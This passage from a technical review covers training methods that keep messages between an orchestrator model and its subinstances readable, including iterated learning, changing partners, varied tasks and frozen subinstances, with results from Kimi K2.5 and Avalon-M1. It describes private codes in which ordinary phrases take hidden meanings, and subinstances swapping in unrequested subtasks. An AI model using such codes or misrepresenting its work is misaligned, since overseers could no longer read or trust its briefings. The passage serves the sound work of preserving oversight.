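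A paraphraser that sees the whole task may also do part of the orchestrator's work. If the orchestrator writes "look into the 1987 final" and the paraphraser knows that the question is about extras, it might send "add up the extras in the 1987 final". The subinstance then succeeds, and the reward reinforces the orchestrator's vague briefing. Context can still help the paraphraser remove irrelevant information, so the developer may want to provide some and instruct the paraphraser to delete information but never add any. A reader model can then restate each briefing before and after paraphrasing, and any difference between the restatements would reveal work that the paraphraser had added.

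## Retraining on fresh learners and changing partners

The sender and receiver had to learn any private meaning that survives paraphrasing, so a model that took no part in their training doesn't know it. In iterated learning, each new generation of learners imitates a limited sample of the previous generation's language, and habits that are hard to learn from a sample tend to disappear. In population training, models keep changing partners, so a habit that only one pair shares stops earning reward.

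The experiments in this section do concern messages, but they date from 2020 to 2023 and used small networks playing games in which one message describes one object, picture or sentence. They are historical background for anyone training large language models today.

### What a chain of learners converges to

Iterated learning began as a model of how human languages change. One learner hears some utterances, adopts a language that would explain them, and produces new utterances for the next learner. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner reasons by the rules of probability. A learner starts with a prior *P*(*h*), the probability it gives each language *h* before hearing anything. After hearing data *d*, it computes the posterior

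*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*) · *P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

and picks a language at random with these probabilities. Griffiths and Kalish proved that the chain then converges to the prior, whatever language the first learner spoke.

To see why, suppose that one generation's languages already follow the prior. Their utterances then have the distribution *P*(*d*), and the next generation speaks *h* with probability

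Σ over *d* of *P*(*h* | *d*) · *P*(*d*) = Σ over *d* of *P*(*d* | *h*) · *P*(*h*) = *P*(*h*)

A distribution of languages that matches the prior therefore stays the same from one learner to the next. Any other starting distribution moves towards the prior, because each learner applies the prior again while the first speaker's influence fades. The only exception is a chain in which speakers of one language never produce anything that fits another.

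For example, "list the run-outs" could mean "list the run-outs" in the ordinary language and "give the total of the extras" in a private one. Learners give the ordinary language a prior of 0.8 and the private one 0.2. Each learner sees one example of the request and the work that followed, and the example matches the previous speaker's language 90% of the time.

After an example of the ordinary meaning, the posterior for the ordinary language is 0.72/0.74, or 0.973. After an example of the private meaning, it is 0.08/0.26, or 0.308. If the previous speaker used the ordinary language, the next learner adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. If the previous speaker used the private language, the probability is 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. Repeating the calculation gives the probability that each generation uses the ordinary meaning:

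| Generation | First speaker used the ordinary meaning | First speaker used the private meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both columns approach 0.8, and the private language keeps 0.2. The chain corrects a private meaning but also degrades perfect usage, until both match the learners' prior.

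This is the argument for using pretrained learners. A randomly initialized network has no preference for English, so a chain of such networks would lose it. A pretrained model gives the ordinary English meaning of "list the run-outs" a high prior probability. If that probability were 0.999, the chain would settle on that meaning with probability 0.999. Griffiths and Kalish interpret the prior broadly, as everything that makes a language easier or harder to learn, including experience from other domains, and pretraining fits that description well.

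The chain can converge slowly, however. The distance to the prior roughly halves each generation with 90% accuracy, but halving it takes about 110 generations with 99.9% accuracy. Thousands of consistent training examples would preserve a private meaning in the same way.

### Where gradient training departs from the theory

The proof applies to learners that sample from their posterior, but not to learners that always pick the most likely language. In the example, one instance of the private meaning makes the private language 69% likely, so a learner of the second kind adopts it. Every such learner therefore adopts whichever language its example fits, and the probability of the ordinary language settles at 0.5 instead of 0.8. If the prior for the ordinary language were above 0.9, one contrary example would never be enough to change the learner's choice, and the probability would settle at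 1.

Griffiths and Kalish note that gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, can be seen as picking the most likely hypothesis. If so, a learner that has seen two examples of the private meaning would keep the ordinary meaning only if its prior for the ordinary meaning were above about 0.988. After ten examples, that prior would have to exceed 0.999999999. Even with strong pretraining, it is therefore essential to restrict what each generation of such learners can learn from the last.

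The theory also leaves out the task, since the chain doesn't reward a language for being useful. A delegating system trains on its task reward again in every cycle, and that reward may favor the private meaning again. The prior therefore predicts the direction in which imitation shifts the language, but not the language that the full cycle produces.

### Seeded iterated learning

Lu and colleagues turned the idea into a training method, which they called seeded iterated learning. The "seed" is a pretrained model. In their one-message games, a cycle has six steps:

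1. Copy the current sender and receiver, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for *k*₁ updates.
3. Have the teacher sender write messages for the training situations, choosing the likeliest word at each point.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages for *k*₂ updates.
5. Freeze the student sender, and train the student receiver on the task with it for *k*₂′ updates.
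6. Discard the teachers and return to step 1.

The student sender never trains on the task reward and learns about the task only from the teacher's messages. The imitation phase is kept short so that the student picks up regular usage before it can memorize the teacher's odd habits. In the translation game, an outside language model usually assigned the student's English a higher probability than its teacher's, which is some evidence that imitation filtered out odd usage.

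Starting each student from the original pretrained model would be closer to the theory. Lu and colleagues tried this, but task performance soon stopped improving, so they start each student from the previous one. They justify this choice with a theorem by Chazelle and Wang (2017), which says that a chain of learners can stay near its starting language if each student stays close to its teacher and the number of examples grows slowly over the generations. The theorem also assumes ideal Bayesian learners, and Lu and colleagues warn that longer imitation could cause overfitting in practice.

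### How long each phase should last

In the object game, Lu and colleagues used *k*₁ = 1,000 and *k*₂ = *k*₂′ = 400. In the translation game, they used 4,000, 200 and 300, so the last two phases added only an eighth to the number of updates. The right values clearly depend on the task, but varying them in the object game showed what goes wrong at each extreme:

- If the teacher trains too briefly, imitation keeps interrupting before it has learned much about the task.
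- If the teacher trains for too long, its language has already drifted, and the student imitates the drift.
- If the student imitates too briefly, it misses what the teacher learned about the task.
- Imitating for too long should pass on the teacher's odd habits, but it did no visible harm when the student learned from the teacher's written messages. It did lower the language score when the student learned to match the teacher's full probabilities for every word.

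The last result matters in practice because developers often train one language model to match another's probabilities, which carry more information than samples do. Here, the extra information is a disadvantage because the probabilities reveal a phrase that the teacher is only starting to favor and that does not yet appear in its most likely message.

A developer could choose *k*₁ by training a teacher without interruption and regularly recording both task success and success with a new receiver. The teacher phase should end before success with a new receiver starts to fall.

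### Results in the two games

The object game was deliberately hard to learn. The networks trained on correct messages for only 10 of the 3,125 objects before training together on 30 more. The task score and the language score both began at about 65%. Joint training raised both, with or without a supervised loss, but the task score ended above the language score, so some successful messages used the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both.

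The translation game used the same networks for French, English and German throughout. The table gives averages over five runs. Surprise is the negative log-probability that an outside language model assigns to the English, so lower values are better. Picture retrieval is the image-model test described earlier.

| Training method | German (BLEU) | English (BLEU) | Surprise | Picture retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
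| Before joint training | 15.7 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Sender frozen | 22.0 | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Task only | 27.1 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
| Task plus supervised loss, weight 0.1 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| Task plus supervised loss, weight 1 | 27.4 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| Task plus supervised loss, weight 5 | 24.6 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.3 | 29.4 | 2.15 | 21.7% |

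Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and the most fluent English, without using any human examples after pretraining. But it didn't improve picture retrieval, while a supervised loss on human examples, with a weight of 1, raised it by about two points. Iterated learning made the English more regular, but the human examples helped slightly more with meaning, which matters more for briefings.

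People didn't clearly favor seeded iterated learning over the supervised loss either. Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to choose the better of two English captions. They preferred captions from seeded iterated learning to those from task-only training in about 87% of comparisons. They preferred them to captions from the supervised loss in just over 60%, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance.

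A KL penalty did worse than unrestrained training on both the German and the English. Lu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the penalty's entropy term, which favors varied text. Without that term, the penalty becomes a likelihood reward, which beat unrestrained training on both scores but still allowed more drift than seeded iterated learning. The penalty in that test compared the model with a general model of image captions, so the result is weak evidence against the usual penalty, which compares a model with its own starting checkpoint.

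The networks also needed the cycle throughout training. When the researchers stopped it after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 updates and continued with ordinary joint training, the English immediately began to deteriorate while the German kept improving. A developer who uses the method should keep cycling until training ends and deploy a student, not a teacher.

These experiments are not strictly reinforcement learning, because the sender learned from an approximate gradient passed back through the receiver instead of from sampled rewards. DeepSeek-R1's training in 2025 included a supervised stage on filtered samples of the model's own reasoning, which resembles one round of the cycle at a much larger scale. But those samples were one model's reasoning, not messages between models, and the filtering may have helped more than the imitation.

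### Adding a supervised loss

In the follow-up *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained both methods for longer in the translation game and found a weakness in each. With a combined task and supervised loss, the English collapsed after about 150,000 updates in repeated runs. A higher weight on the supervised loss only delayed the collapse, and it reduced task performance. With seeded iterated learning, the English did not collapse and the sender's text looked fluent, but the sender gave human-written English a much lower probability, which means it had become worse at modelling what people write.

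The combined method adds the supervised loss only to the teacher's training:

teacher's loss = task loss + α · loss on human examples

student's loss = loss on the teacher's messages

The combined method avoided the collapse, matched both parent methods on the task, and finished with the best English. It fit human text better than seeded iterated learning did, but worse than the supervised method did.

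The researchers suspected that conflicting gradients caused the collapse. The human examples were translated talks, while the task used image captions, so the two losses could push the same weights in different directions. They measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they agree, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed. The cosine stayed around 0 at first, then turned negative when the English collapsed. It showed no such trend in the combined method. This is a correlation from one game, and the researchers say the exact mechanism is unclear. Still, the cosine is easy to log, and a lasting fall below zero would be a useful warning that the anchor data no longer suits the task.

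They also tried adding human examples to the messages that the student imitates. This was unstable, and even the best mixture did worse than adding the supervised loss to the teacher. They argue that imitation works by extracting the regularities of one language, and that mixing two disrupts it. If the same holds for larger models, a developer should put human-written briefings in the teacher phase.

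### Why changing partners discourages a private code

If each attempt in the two-message game described earlier pairs a random sender with a random receiver, a sender's slope depends on how often receivers follow the ordinary meaning on average, and a receiver's slope depends on how often senders use the ordinary phrase on average. Suppose one sender uses the ordinary phrase only 30% of the time and its receiver follows it 60% of the time. Trained only with each other, the two end up with reversed meanings. If the same sender is instead placed in a population whose senders average 70% and whose receivers average 60%, the slope is 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 for the sender and 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4 for the receivers, so both move towards ordinary usage.

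If all the senders start at 30%, the population reverses its meanings just as the pair did. Changing partners corrects only the habits that partners don't share.

In the invented cricket case, the private code "list the run-outs" succeeds 81% of the time with the trained subinstance and 33% with an outsider. Suppose a plain request to add up the extras succeeds 80% of the time with the trained subinstance and 74% with the outsider. If a share *f* of attempts uses the outsider, the private code succeeds in 81 − 48*f* percent of attempts and the plain request in 80 − 6*f* percent, so the plain request succeeds more often once *f* exceeds about 2.4%. If the private code succeeded 90% of the time with the trained subinstance, *f* would have to exceed about 20%.

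This calculation assumes that the orchestrator can't tell which partner it has. Otherwise it could use the private code with the trained subinstance and plain English with other partners. In a long task, the style of the first report might reveal the partner, so a developer should either change partners between briefings or check whether briefings differ by recipient.

### A growing population

Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, argued that a fixed population doesn't stay varied. Its members start with different random weights, but they train together for so long that they all converge on the same private conventions. The researchers therefore kept adding new members and trained two "meta-agents", a speaker and a listener, to work with all of them:

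1. Train a first speaker and listener on 5,000 human examples.
2. Save copies of the newest speaker and listener in a buffer, which holds up to 200 of each.
3. Train the meta-listener with the saved speakers, and the meta-speaker with the saved listeners.
4. Train the newest speaker with the meta-listener and the newest listener with the meta-speaker, then give both a short round of supervised training on the human examples.
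5. Return to step 2 until the meta-agents stop improving, then fine-tune them on the human examples.

Step 3 uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. For each saved partner, the meta-agent makes a trial update on one batch of games, then plays a second batch with the updated weights. Training then changes its original weights to improve its performance on the second batches, summed over all the partners.

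In a picture game, the speaker described a photograph in English and the listener picked that photograph out of 10. In a text game, the speaker described an English sentence in German and the listener picked that English sentence out of 15. The table compares the messages with human-written ones.

| Training method | English, picture game (BLEU) | German, text game (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 24.2 | 20.8 |
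| Supervised self-play | 26.1 | 21.7 |
| Seeded iterated learning | 25.6 | 21.6 |
| Fixed population with meta-learning | 25.4 | 21.1 |
| Population with members periodically reset to pretrained versions | 28.4 | 23.9 |
| Growing population with meta-learning | 29.3 | 25.2 |

The fixed population did no better than the methods that train a single pair, which supports Gupta and colleagues' argument about lost variety. Resetting members gave most of the benefit of the full method and would be simpler to implement. But one of its sample messages ends "bed and bed and bed", so some messages can be broken even when the average score is good. In the text game, the supervised model reached 24.6 with no further training when it sampled from its 40 most likely words instead of always taking the top one, so its score of 20.8 may understate what it had learned.

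The test with new partners is more relevant to private codes. Gupta and colleagues trained five pairs of meta-agents from different random seeds and tested every combination of speaker and listener. Success barely fell when the partners came from different runs, whereas speakers and listeners from the fixed-population method did noticeably better with their own partners. All five runs used the same human examples, so the test does not show that agents trained on different data would understand each other equally well.

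The meta-agents also did better with people than agents trained by any other method, though not as well as two people playing together. The human speakers' messages were probably easier than usual, because the researchers discarded those that five human listeners didn't judge consistently and those that differed too much from the reference caption.

In ablations, accuracy fell when new members trained with a random saved partner instead of a meta-agent, and fell further when the meta-agent started from scratch in every round. Lu and colleagues also found that a full reset hurt task performance. Fresh learners are useful for filtering a language, but in both studies, task results were better when some learning carried over.

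The buffer is the main obstacle to using this method with large models, because storing 200 full copies would be impractical. A developer could instead save each past version as a small set of additional weights on top of one base model, but all the versions would then share that base model's habits.

### When a larger population does not help

In human communities and in laboratory games with people, larger groups tend to develop simpler and more consistent languages. *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* (Rita, Strub and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the same is true of neural networks. The networks invented a language to describe objects with four properties, so the experiment measures how regular the language is, not whether it resembles English.

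When every network was trained identically, larger populations brought no improvement. The researchers measured agreement between speakers, consistency, accuracy on new objects, and whether similar objects got similar messages. All four measures correlated negatively with population size, with correlations between −0.14 and −0.52.

They then varied how often the speakers and listeners received updates. Fast speakers with slow listeners produced much more regular languages, and the reverse produced worse ones. A fast listener can learn almost any set of distinct messages before the speaker changes again, so the speaker gets a high reward for nearly any code. A slow listener barely changes between the speaker's updates, so the speaker has to find messages the listener already handles well. For a delegating system, this suggests updating the subinstances less often than the orchestrator. A pretrained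 subinstance handles ordinary English best at first, so slow updates should favor English for longer.

Larger populations began to help when each network had its own randomly chosen learning speed. Going from 2 to 20 speakers and listeners made speakers agree much more and raised the score for giving similar objects similar messages by 22% on average, and results varied less between runs. Even so, no population did better than the best single pair with well-chosen speeds. Rita and colleagues' results therefore favor tuning the relative speeds of one pair before training a population, at least if the aim is a regular language, though testing whether messages work with other partners requires more than a single pair.

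Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained large populations on realistic image datasets and more complex tasks. Reinforcement learning sometimes became unstable in these harder settings. Established remedies worked, but a developer shouldn't expect scale alone to make training steadier. *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication* (2023) notes that larger populations had generally not brought significant benefits. It divides the networks into fixed sender-receiver pairs and limits how far members of different pairs can adapt to each other. This addresses the same problem that Gupta and colleagues identified, which is that a population acts like one large pair if all the networks adapt to each other.

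### Copies that share weights are not a population

If a delegating system runs 16 subinstances that all share one set of weights, they amount to a single partner rather than a population, because an update that teaches a private meaning to one of them teaches it to all. Swapping one for another changes nothing, and in the two-message game the average over them equals the value for a single receiver. Different prompts or more random sampling can vary what the copies write, but the private meaning is still in the weights they share.

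Useful variety has to come from models that the current updates don't reach:

- Earlier checkpoints from the same run are the easiest to obtain. They don't know conventions that arose later, but they do know the older ones, so the set should include the starting checkpoint.
- Receivers from separate runs have had no chance to learn this run's private code. If, as Sullivan and Koller suggest, each run drifts in its own direction, their habits should also differ from one another.
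- Models from other developers differ most, though they may be less skilled at the task and need more computation to host.

Lowe and colleagues' population version of supervised self-play, which did better than a single pair, also depended on separately trained networks.

Training with partners that have different weights is still not enough to keep messages readable if all the models understand text that people don't. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, models from two companies cooperated well through compressed text that people struggled to read. A population of such models might keep the compressed text, because every partner understands it. Griffiths and Kalish's result suggests the same, because a chain of learners converges to what the learners find natural, not to what the people supervising them find natural.

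### Errors that every generation repeats

Imitation removes irregular habits most easily. If the teacher makes a mistake every time, the student learns it as a regular part of the language. In one of Lu and colleagues' samples, the picture shows a dog looking at a camera, but the pretrained sender wrote that the dog was coming "to look at the goal", probably because the French word *objectif* can mean either a lens or a goal. After many generations of seeded iterated learning, the sender still made the mistake, writing that the dog was going "to look at the objective".

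New errors can survive too. The trained sender's captions for a man cooking burgers and a man climbing a wall both contain the meaningless fragment "datad", which the pretrained sender hadn't used for either. It seems to have become a stock replacement for rare words, and imitation passed it on because the teacher used it consistently.

A private meaning attached to ordinary words is even harder to remove. If the teacher writes "list the run-outs" to request the extras, the student learns to write the same fluent sentence. The receiver holds the private reading, and step 5 of seeded iterated learning trains the student receiver on task reward alone, so each cycle teaches that reading again. Imitation constrains only the sender, so the messages could score perfectly as English throughout.

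A developer could also restrain the receiver by training it to imitate work that matches the ordinary meaning of each briefing. Or the developer could restart the receiver from the pretrained checkpoint in every cycle and keep its training short. The receiver would then be able to follow ordinary requests immediately but would have to relearn private ones each time. This extension is untested, and a simple private code might take only a few updates to relearn.

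### What carries over to subtasks

None of these experiments measured whether a receiver did a subtask that a person could name, or whether the sender had divided a larger task sensibly.

Changing partners should still help with one part of subtask structure, because it directly rewards briefings that a new receiver can carry out. It helps much less with how the task is divided. In the software-subscription example, any competent partner would answer the three briefings correctly, but the question about which tools exchange data would still be missing. Seeded iterated learning could make that omission permanent, since a student that imitates the teacher's briefings also learns to leave out the ones the teacher never sends.

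Training with unfamiliar partners can also teach the orchestrator to delegate less. If these partners often fail, it may get more reward by doing the work itself or by sending the same briefing to several subinstances. Its remaining messages could be readable even if the work is no longer being divided. Anyone training with a varied population should therefore track the share of the work that subinstances do and how many briefings are duplicates, as well as success with new partners.

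## Keeping subtasks meaningful with varied tasks and frozen subinstances

In the invented cricket case, "list the run-outs" could come to mean "add up the extras" for two reasons. Every question asked for extras, so the misuse never lowered the reward, and training could change how the subinstance read the phrase. A developer can remove the first cause by varying the tasks so that some questions need an actual list of run-outs. Freezing the subinstances' weights while the orchestrator trains removes the second, because they keep reading the phrase as they did at the start.

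The evidence on task variety comes from a 2021 experiment with small networks that gave and followed instructions. Two systems from 2026 use large language models that delegate real work. Kimi K2.5 freezes its subinstances, while Avalon-M1 trains them along with the orchestrator. Their developers measured task success and some features of how the systems divided work, but they did not measure whether briefings kept their ordinary meaning.

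### Why varied tasks discourage private meanings

In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas studied systems in which an instructor sees the state of the task and picks a message, and an executor reads the message and picks an action. Because the message is an instruction, this setup is closer to delegation than the picture and translation games are.

They began with the two-message game described earlier. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends "push red" or "push blue", and the executor pushes a button. In the original task, the correct button is red for a triangle and blue for a square. They added a second task with the colours swapped. Each task has its own instructor, but both instructors share one executor.

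Let *p* be the probability that the original task's instructor sends "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square, and *q* the same probability for the swapped task's instructor. As before, *b* is the probability that the executor does what the phrase ordinarily means. Then

success on the original task = *pb* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)

success on the swapped task = *q*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*)*b*

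Training on both tasks maximises the sum, whose slopes are

2*b* − 1 for *p*, −(2*b* − 1) for *q*, and 2(*p* − *q*) for *b*

Suppose both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. A pair that trains only on the original task ends up with reversed meanings, because the executor's slope is −0.4. The swapped task contributes +0.4, which cancels this, as it would for any habit that both instructors share at the start. Meanwhile *p* rises and *q* falls, because each instructor does better by using ordinary phrases with an executor that usually understands them. When *p* reaches 0.4 and *q* reaches 0.2, the executor's slope is +0.4, so the executor also moves towards ordinary usage.

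Jacob and colleagues proved that the executor never drifts in this game if the two instructors start the same and the executor starts above one half. Both conditions matter. If *p* starts at 0.2, *q* at 0.5 and *b* at 0.6, the executor's slope is −0.6, and its reading reverses before the instructors can correct it.

A private code can still earn full reward. If the executor reads every phrase in reverse and both instructors allow for it (*p* = 0, *q* = 1, *b* = 0), the system succeeds every time at both tasks. Task variety changes which starting points lead to that code but doesn't make the code less rewarding.

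In the cricket case, a developer could add questions about run-outs, catches and the toss. If "list the run-outs" produced a total of the extras, the system would fail the run-out questions unless it also found another phrase for them. A complete swap of phrases would still work, but it would be harder to reach by small steps because partial swaps would lose reward.

This protection weakens if the subinstance can tell which kind of question it is helping with. The pair could then give "list the run-outs" a private meaning for some questions while keeping its ordinary meaning for others. It therefore helps if the same phrase has to work in contexts that look alike to the subinstance but need different answers.

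### The strategy-game experiment

Jacob and colleagues tested the idea on a larger problem, MiniRTS, a strategy game in which a player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the opponent's base. An earlier project had recorded 5,392 games in which one person wrote instructions and another carried them out, which gave 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions. The researchers first trained an instructor and an executor, each with fewer than 3 million parameters, to imitate these people. The instructor could only choose from the 500 most common instructions, which prevented its wording from drifting, but the instructions could still change in meaning.

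They then trained both networks by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss or a draw. To create more tasks, they varied how much damage each type of unit does to the others, which changes which units are worth building. Each set of rules had its own instructor, and all the instructors started with the same weights and shared one executor.

The researchers looked for drift by pairing the executors with instructors they had not trained with. One instructor had only imitated people, and the others had trained separately on the rules used in the test. The table gives win rates for an executor that trained only on the original rules and one that also trained on two variants.

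| Instructor | Rules in the test | One set of rules, 15,000 games | One set of rules, 45,000 games | Three sets of rules, 15,000 games each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor's own | Original | 65.7% | 86.9% | 76.5% |
| Imitation only | Original | 48.4% | 59.2% | 60.7% |
| Trained separately | Variant D | 74.8% | 85.9% | 88.3% |
| Trained separately | Variant E | 57.5% | 68.7% | 72.9% |
| Trained separately | Variant F | 73.2% | 83.8% | 87.3% |

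Jacob and colleagues mainly compare executors that played the same number of games per set of rules. In that comparison, the executor trained on three sets of rules has a success rate 12 to 15 points higher with new instructors, but it also played three times as many games in total. The last two columns give a fairer comparison because both executors played 45,000 games, and the advantage there is 1.5 to 4.2 points. Most of the larger gap therefore seems to come from extra practice.

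The pattern in those two columns still fits the theory. The executor trained on one set of rules had a win rate 10.4 points higher with its own instructor, but slightly lower with every new one. It had apparently come to depend more on its partner. But part of the difference arose because its own instructor had played the original game three times as often as the corresponding instructor in the other system.

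Win rates also depend on both skill at the game and understanding of the instructions. Tripling the training on one set of rules raised success with new instructors by about 11 points, although longer joint training gives meanings more time to drift. The executor trained on three sets of rules won only 33.2% of games in variant D with a random instructor, which shows that the instructions did affect the results.

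A second test measures meaning more directly. The researchers told the executors to build a randomly chosen type of unit and recorded which type they built. For each type, they calculated the share of cases in which the executor built something else, then added up these shares. The total was 2.98 after training on one set of rules and 1.98 after training on three. If the total covers the six types that the paper names, the executors built the wrong unit about half the time after training on one set and about a third of the time after training on three, which is still a high rate. The researchers don't report the total for the executor that had only imitated people, so some of the errors may predate reinforcement learning.

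Training rewarded the changes in meaning. Under the original rules, spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordsmen, so an executor that builds spearmen when told to build swordsmen wins more often. In a delegating system, a subinstance could likewise learn to replace the requested subtask with one that usually helps more. The final answers would improve, but the briefings would become a less accurate record of the work. With several sets of rules, the same substitution is less likely to help every time.

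Varying the rules did little harm to performance. When each set of rules got the same number of training games, training on three sets gave a higher win rate in three of the four games tested. When the total number of training games was the same, training on one set did better in three of the four, by up to 12 points, but it produced a system for only one game.

### What freezing the receiver does

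Freezing the executor in the two-message game fixes *b*, so only the instructor learns. From *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.6, the instructor's slope stays at +0.2 and it ends up always using the ordinary phrase, whereas joint training from the same point leads to reversed meanings. In Rita and colleagues' experiments, slow receiver updates produced more regular languages, and freezing is the extreme case of slow updates.

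The example also shows that this approach limits performance. Once *a* reaches 1, the success rate equals *b*, so the system never does better than 60%, while joint training reaches 100% with its private code.

A frozen receiver keeps interpreting a phrase the same way, even if that isn't the ordinary meaning. If *b* starts below one half, the instructor's slope is negative, and the instructor learns to use the phrases in reverse. Suppose a frozen subinstance always reports the match total when a briefing asks for "the extras in each innings". An orchestrator that needs the match total may learn to ask for the extras in each innings, which would mislead a person reading the briefing. Before freezing a model, a developer should test it on clear human-written briefings to find the requests it misreads.

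Developers can also freeze the main model and train its subagents. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025) surveys systems that do this with subagents such as searchers and planners. In one design, a search subagent receives a reward of 1 if the main model answers correctly from the documents the subagent found, and 0 otherwise. In a delegating system, this would push reports towards text that the original orchestrator can use, while the orchestrator's briefings would keep their original style.

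### Kimi K2.5 trains only the orchestrator

The Agent Swarm in *Kimi K2.5* is a large-scale example of a trained orchestrator with frozen subinstances. The subinstances run on fixed checkpoints from earlier in the model's training. The orchestrator decides when to create them and what to ask of them. Training treats their reports as observations, like search results, so only the orchestrator's own text contributes to the update.

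The developers give two reasons for this design. First, credit assignment is difficult because you can't tell from the final answer alone which subinstances did their jobs. Second, training everything together can be unstable. Neither reason concerns readability, so any benefit for the wording of briefings is a side effect, which they did not measure.

The reward has three parts:

total reward = λ₁ · *r*_parallel + λ₂ · *r*_finish + *r*_perf

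The last term, *r*_perf, scores the finished task. The first term rewards the orchestrator for creating subinstances, because it may otherwise learn to do everything itself, which the developers call serial collapse. But this term alone would encourage it to create many subinstances without dividing the task meaningfully, so the middle term rewards the share of subtasks that the subinstances complete. The weights on the first two terms shrink to zero during training, so by the end only the score for the finished task is rewarded.

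The completion term is a weak check on subtask structure. An orchestrator could presumably score well by sending easy briefings that contribute nothing to the answer. The term also can't detect a missing briefing, such as the question about which tools exchange data in the software-subscription example.

The developers also limit the length of an attempt by its critical steps:

critical steps = Σ over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subinstance)

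Suppose checking each of five cricket matches takes ten steps. One subinstance that checks them all needs 1 + 50 = 51 critical steps, while five working at once need 1 + 10 = 11. Counting critical steps therefore favors dividing the work evenly, but it doesn't penalize duplicates, since five subinstances that all check the same match also need 11. Duplication lowers the reward only if the unchecked matches matter.

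On BrowseComp, the benchmark of hard web searches, accuracy rose from 60.6% for a single agent to 78.4% with the Agent Swarm. A single agent that cleared its old context when it ran out of space reached 74.9%. Much of the gain may therefore come from handling long contexts better. On WideSearch, which tests broad information gathering, the score rose from 72.7% to 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The main text reports no run in which the subinstances were also trained, so these results don't show what freezing contributed.

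To save computation, the developers first trained the orchestrator with small subinstances and later switched to larger ones. This may also help readability, because early briefings had to work for a weaker model, which probably favors explicit instructions. But the orchestrator could change its style after the switch, and the regularization term, like the one in Kimi K2's training, doesn't keep it close to its original wording.

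According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, K2.5 is the only surveyed industrial system whose developers publicly describe training the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, but the published details are not enough to reproduce the training.

### Avalon-M1 trains every agent on one reward

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach. One model with 120 billion parameters plays both the orchestrator, called the "CEO", and up to eight subinstances, called specialists. The CEO writes a plan and hires specialists, giving each a role description. The specialists stay for the whole task, share files and write to each other on a message board.

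Every token that any agent wrote in an attempt gets the same advantage, as in Wu and colleagues' baseline. The advantage is based on 16 attempts at each task. A time limit rewards working in parallel when a task is too long for one agent to finish in time, and this limit rose from two hours to just over five during training. Like K2.5's developers, the researchers also penalized attempts that used too few subinstances.

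Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model for three epochs on 38,374 examples from another language model, GLM-5.2. The method section describes no KL penalty and no later supervised training. The nearest thing to a control on wording is a rule that excludes text from the update when an agent repeats the same short passage at least 20 times. Avalon-M1 therefore uses little besides the initial fine-tuning to keep its language stable.

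The average score on 16 held-out benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. This weakens K2.5's case for freezing, because it shows a system can improve with one shared advantage. But Zarov and colleagues needed large batches and expect the approach to become harder with more agents. They didn't train a version with frozen subinstances for comparison.

### How the division of work changed

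In tasks that involve building software from scratch, the CEO's opening plans changed during training. Early on, 71% of the plans split the software into components and assigned them to different agents, but by the end only 36% did. Plans in which one agent builds and others test and review rose from 22% to 49%. These figures come from a language-model judge that classified 7,906 attempts, and people who checked a sample agreed with it 95% of the time. On held-out software benchmarks, component plans fell from 62% after the supervised start to 17% at the end.

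Other measures changed in the same direction:

- The share of specialists hired as lead engineers rose from about 1% to 11% in these software tasks.
- The share of attempts, across all tasks, in which at least one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%.
- Reviewing roles such as verifier or critic rose from 13% to 26% of hires.

The lead engineers did production work as well as passing on instructions. They used tools for this work twice as often as the other specialists did, and only 6.5% of their tool calls were for coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

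A person can still describe the new division of work, so joint training did not make it meaningless. More review should also help catch errors. In one example, a test engineer traced a failed test to a particular function in a teammate's code. The teammate changed the function as suggested and reported the improved score. Both messages are in clear English.

But a supervisor may learn less from the new plans about the largest part of the job. Five briefings for five components describe how the system has divided the product, whereas if one agent builds everything, that division happens inside its own work and the messages mainly cover testing and review. The share of work each briefing covers is therefore worth tracking along with its wording.

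### Shorter reasoning that other agents can read

Avalon-M1's reasoning became more clipped over training. Zarov and colleagues counted how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared per 100 words of reasoning by the CEO and specialists, excluding code, and found that the count fell, though not steadily. They suggest that the model may have learned to save words under time pressure, but they didn't test this.

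The count covers only reasoning, so it is not direct evidence that messages such as briefings or reports became less readable. It is also crude, since "check scorecard, add extras" has no articles but is still clear. A developer could easily make the same count for messages and compare it with how well an outside reader understands them.

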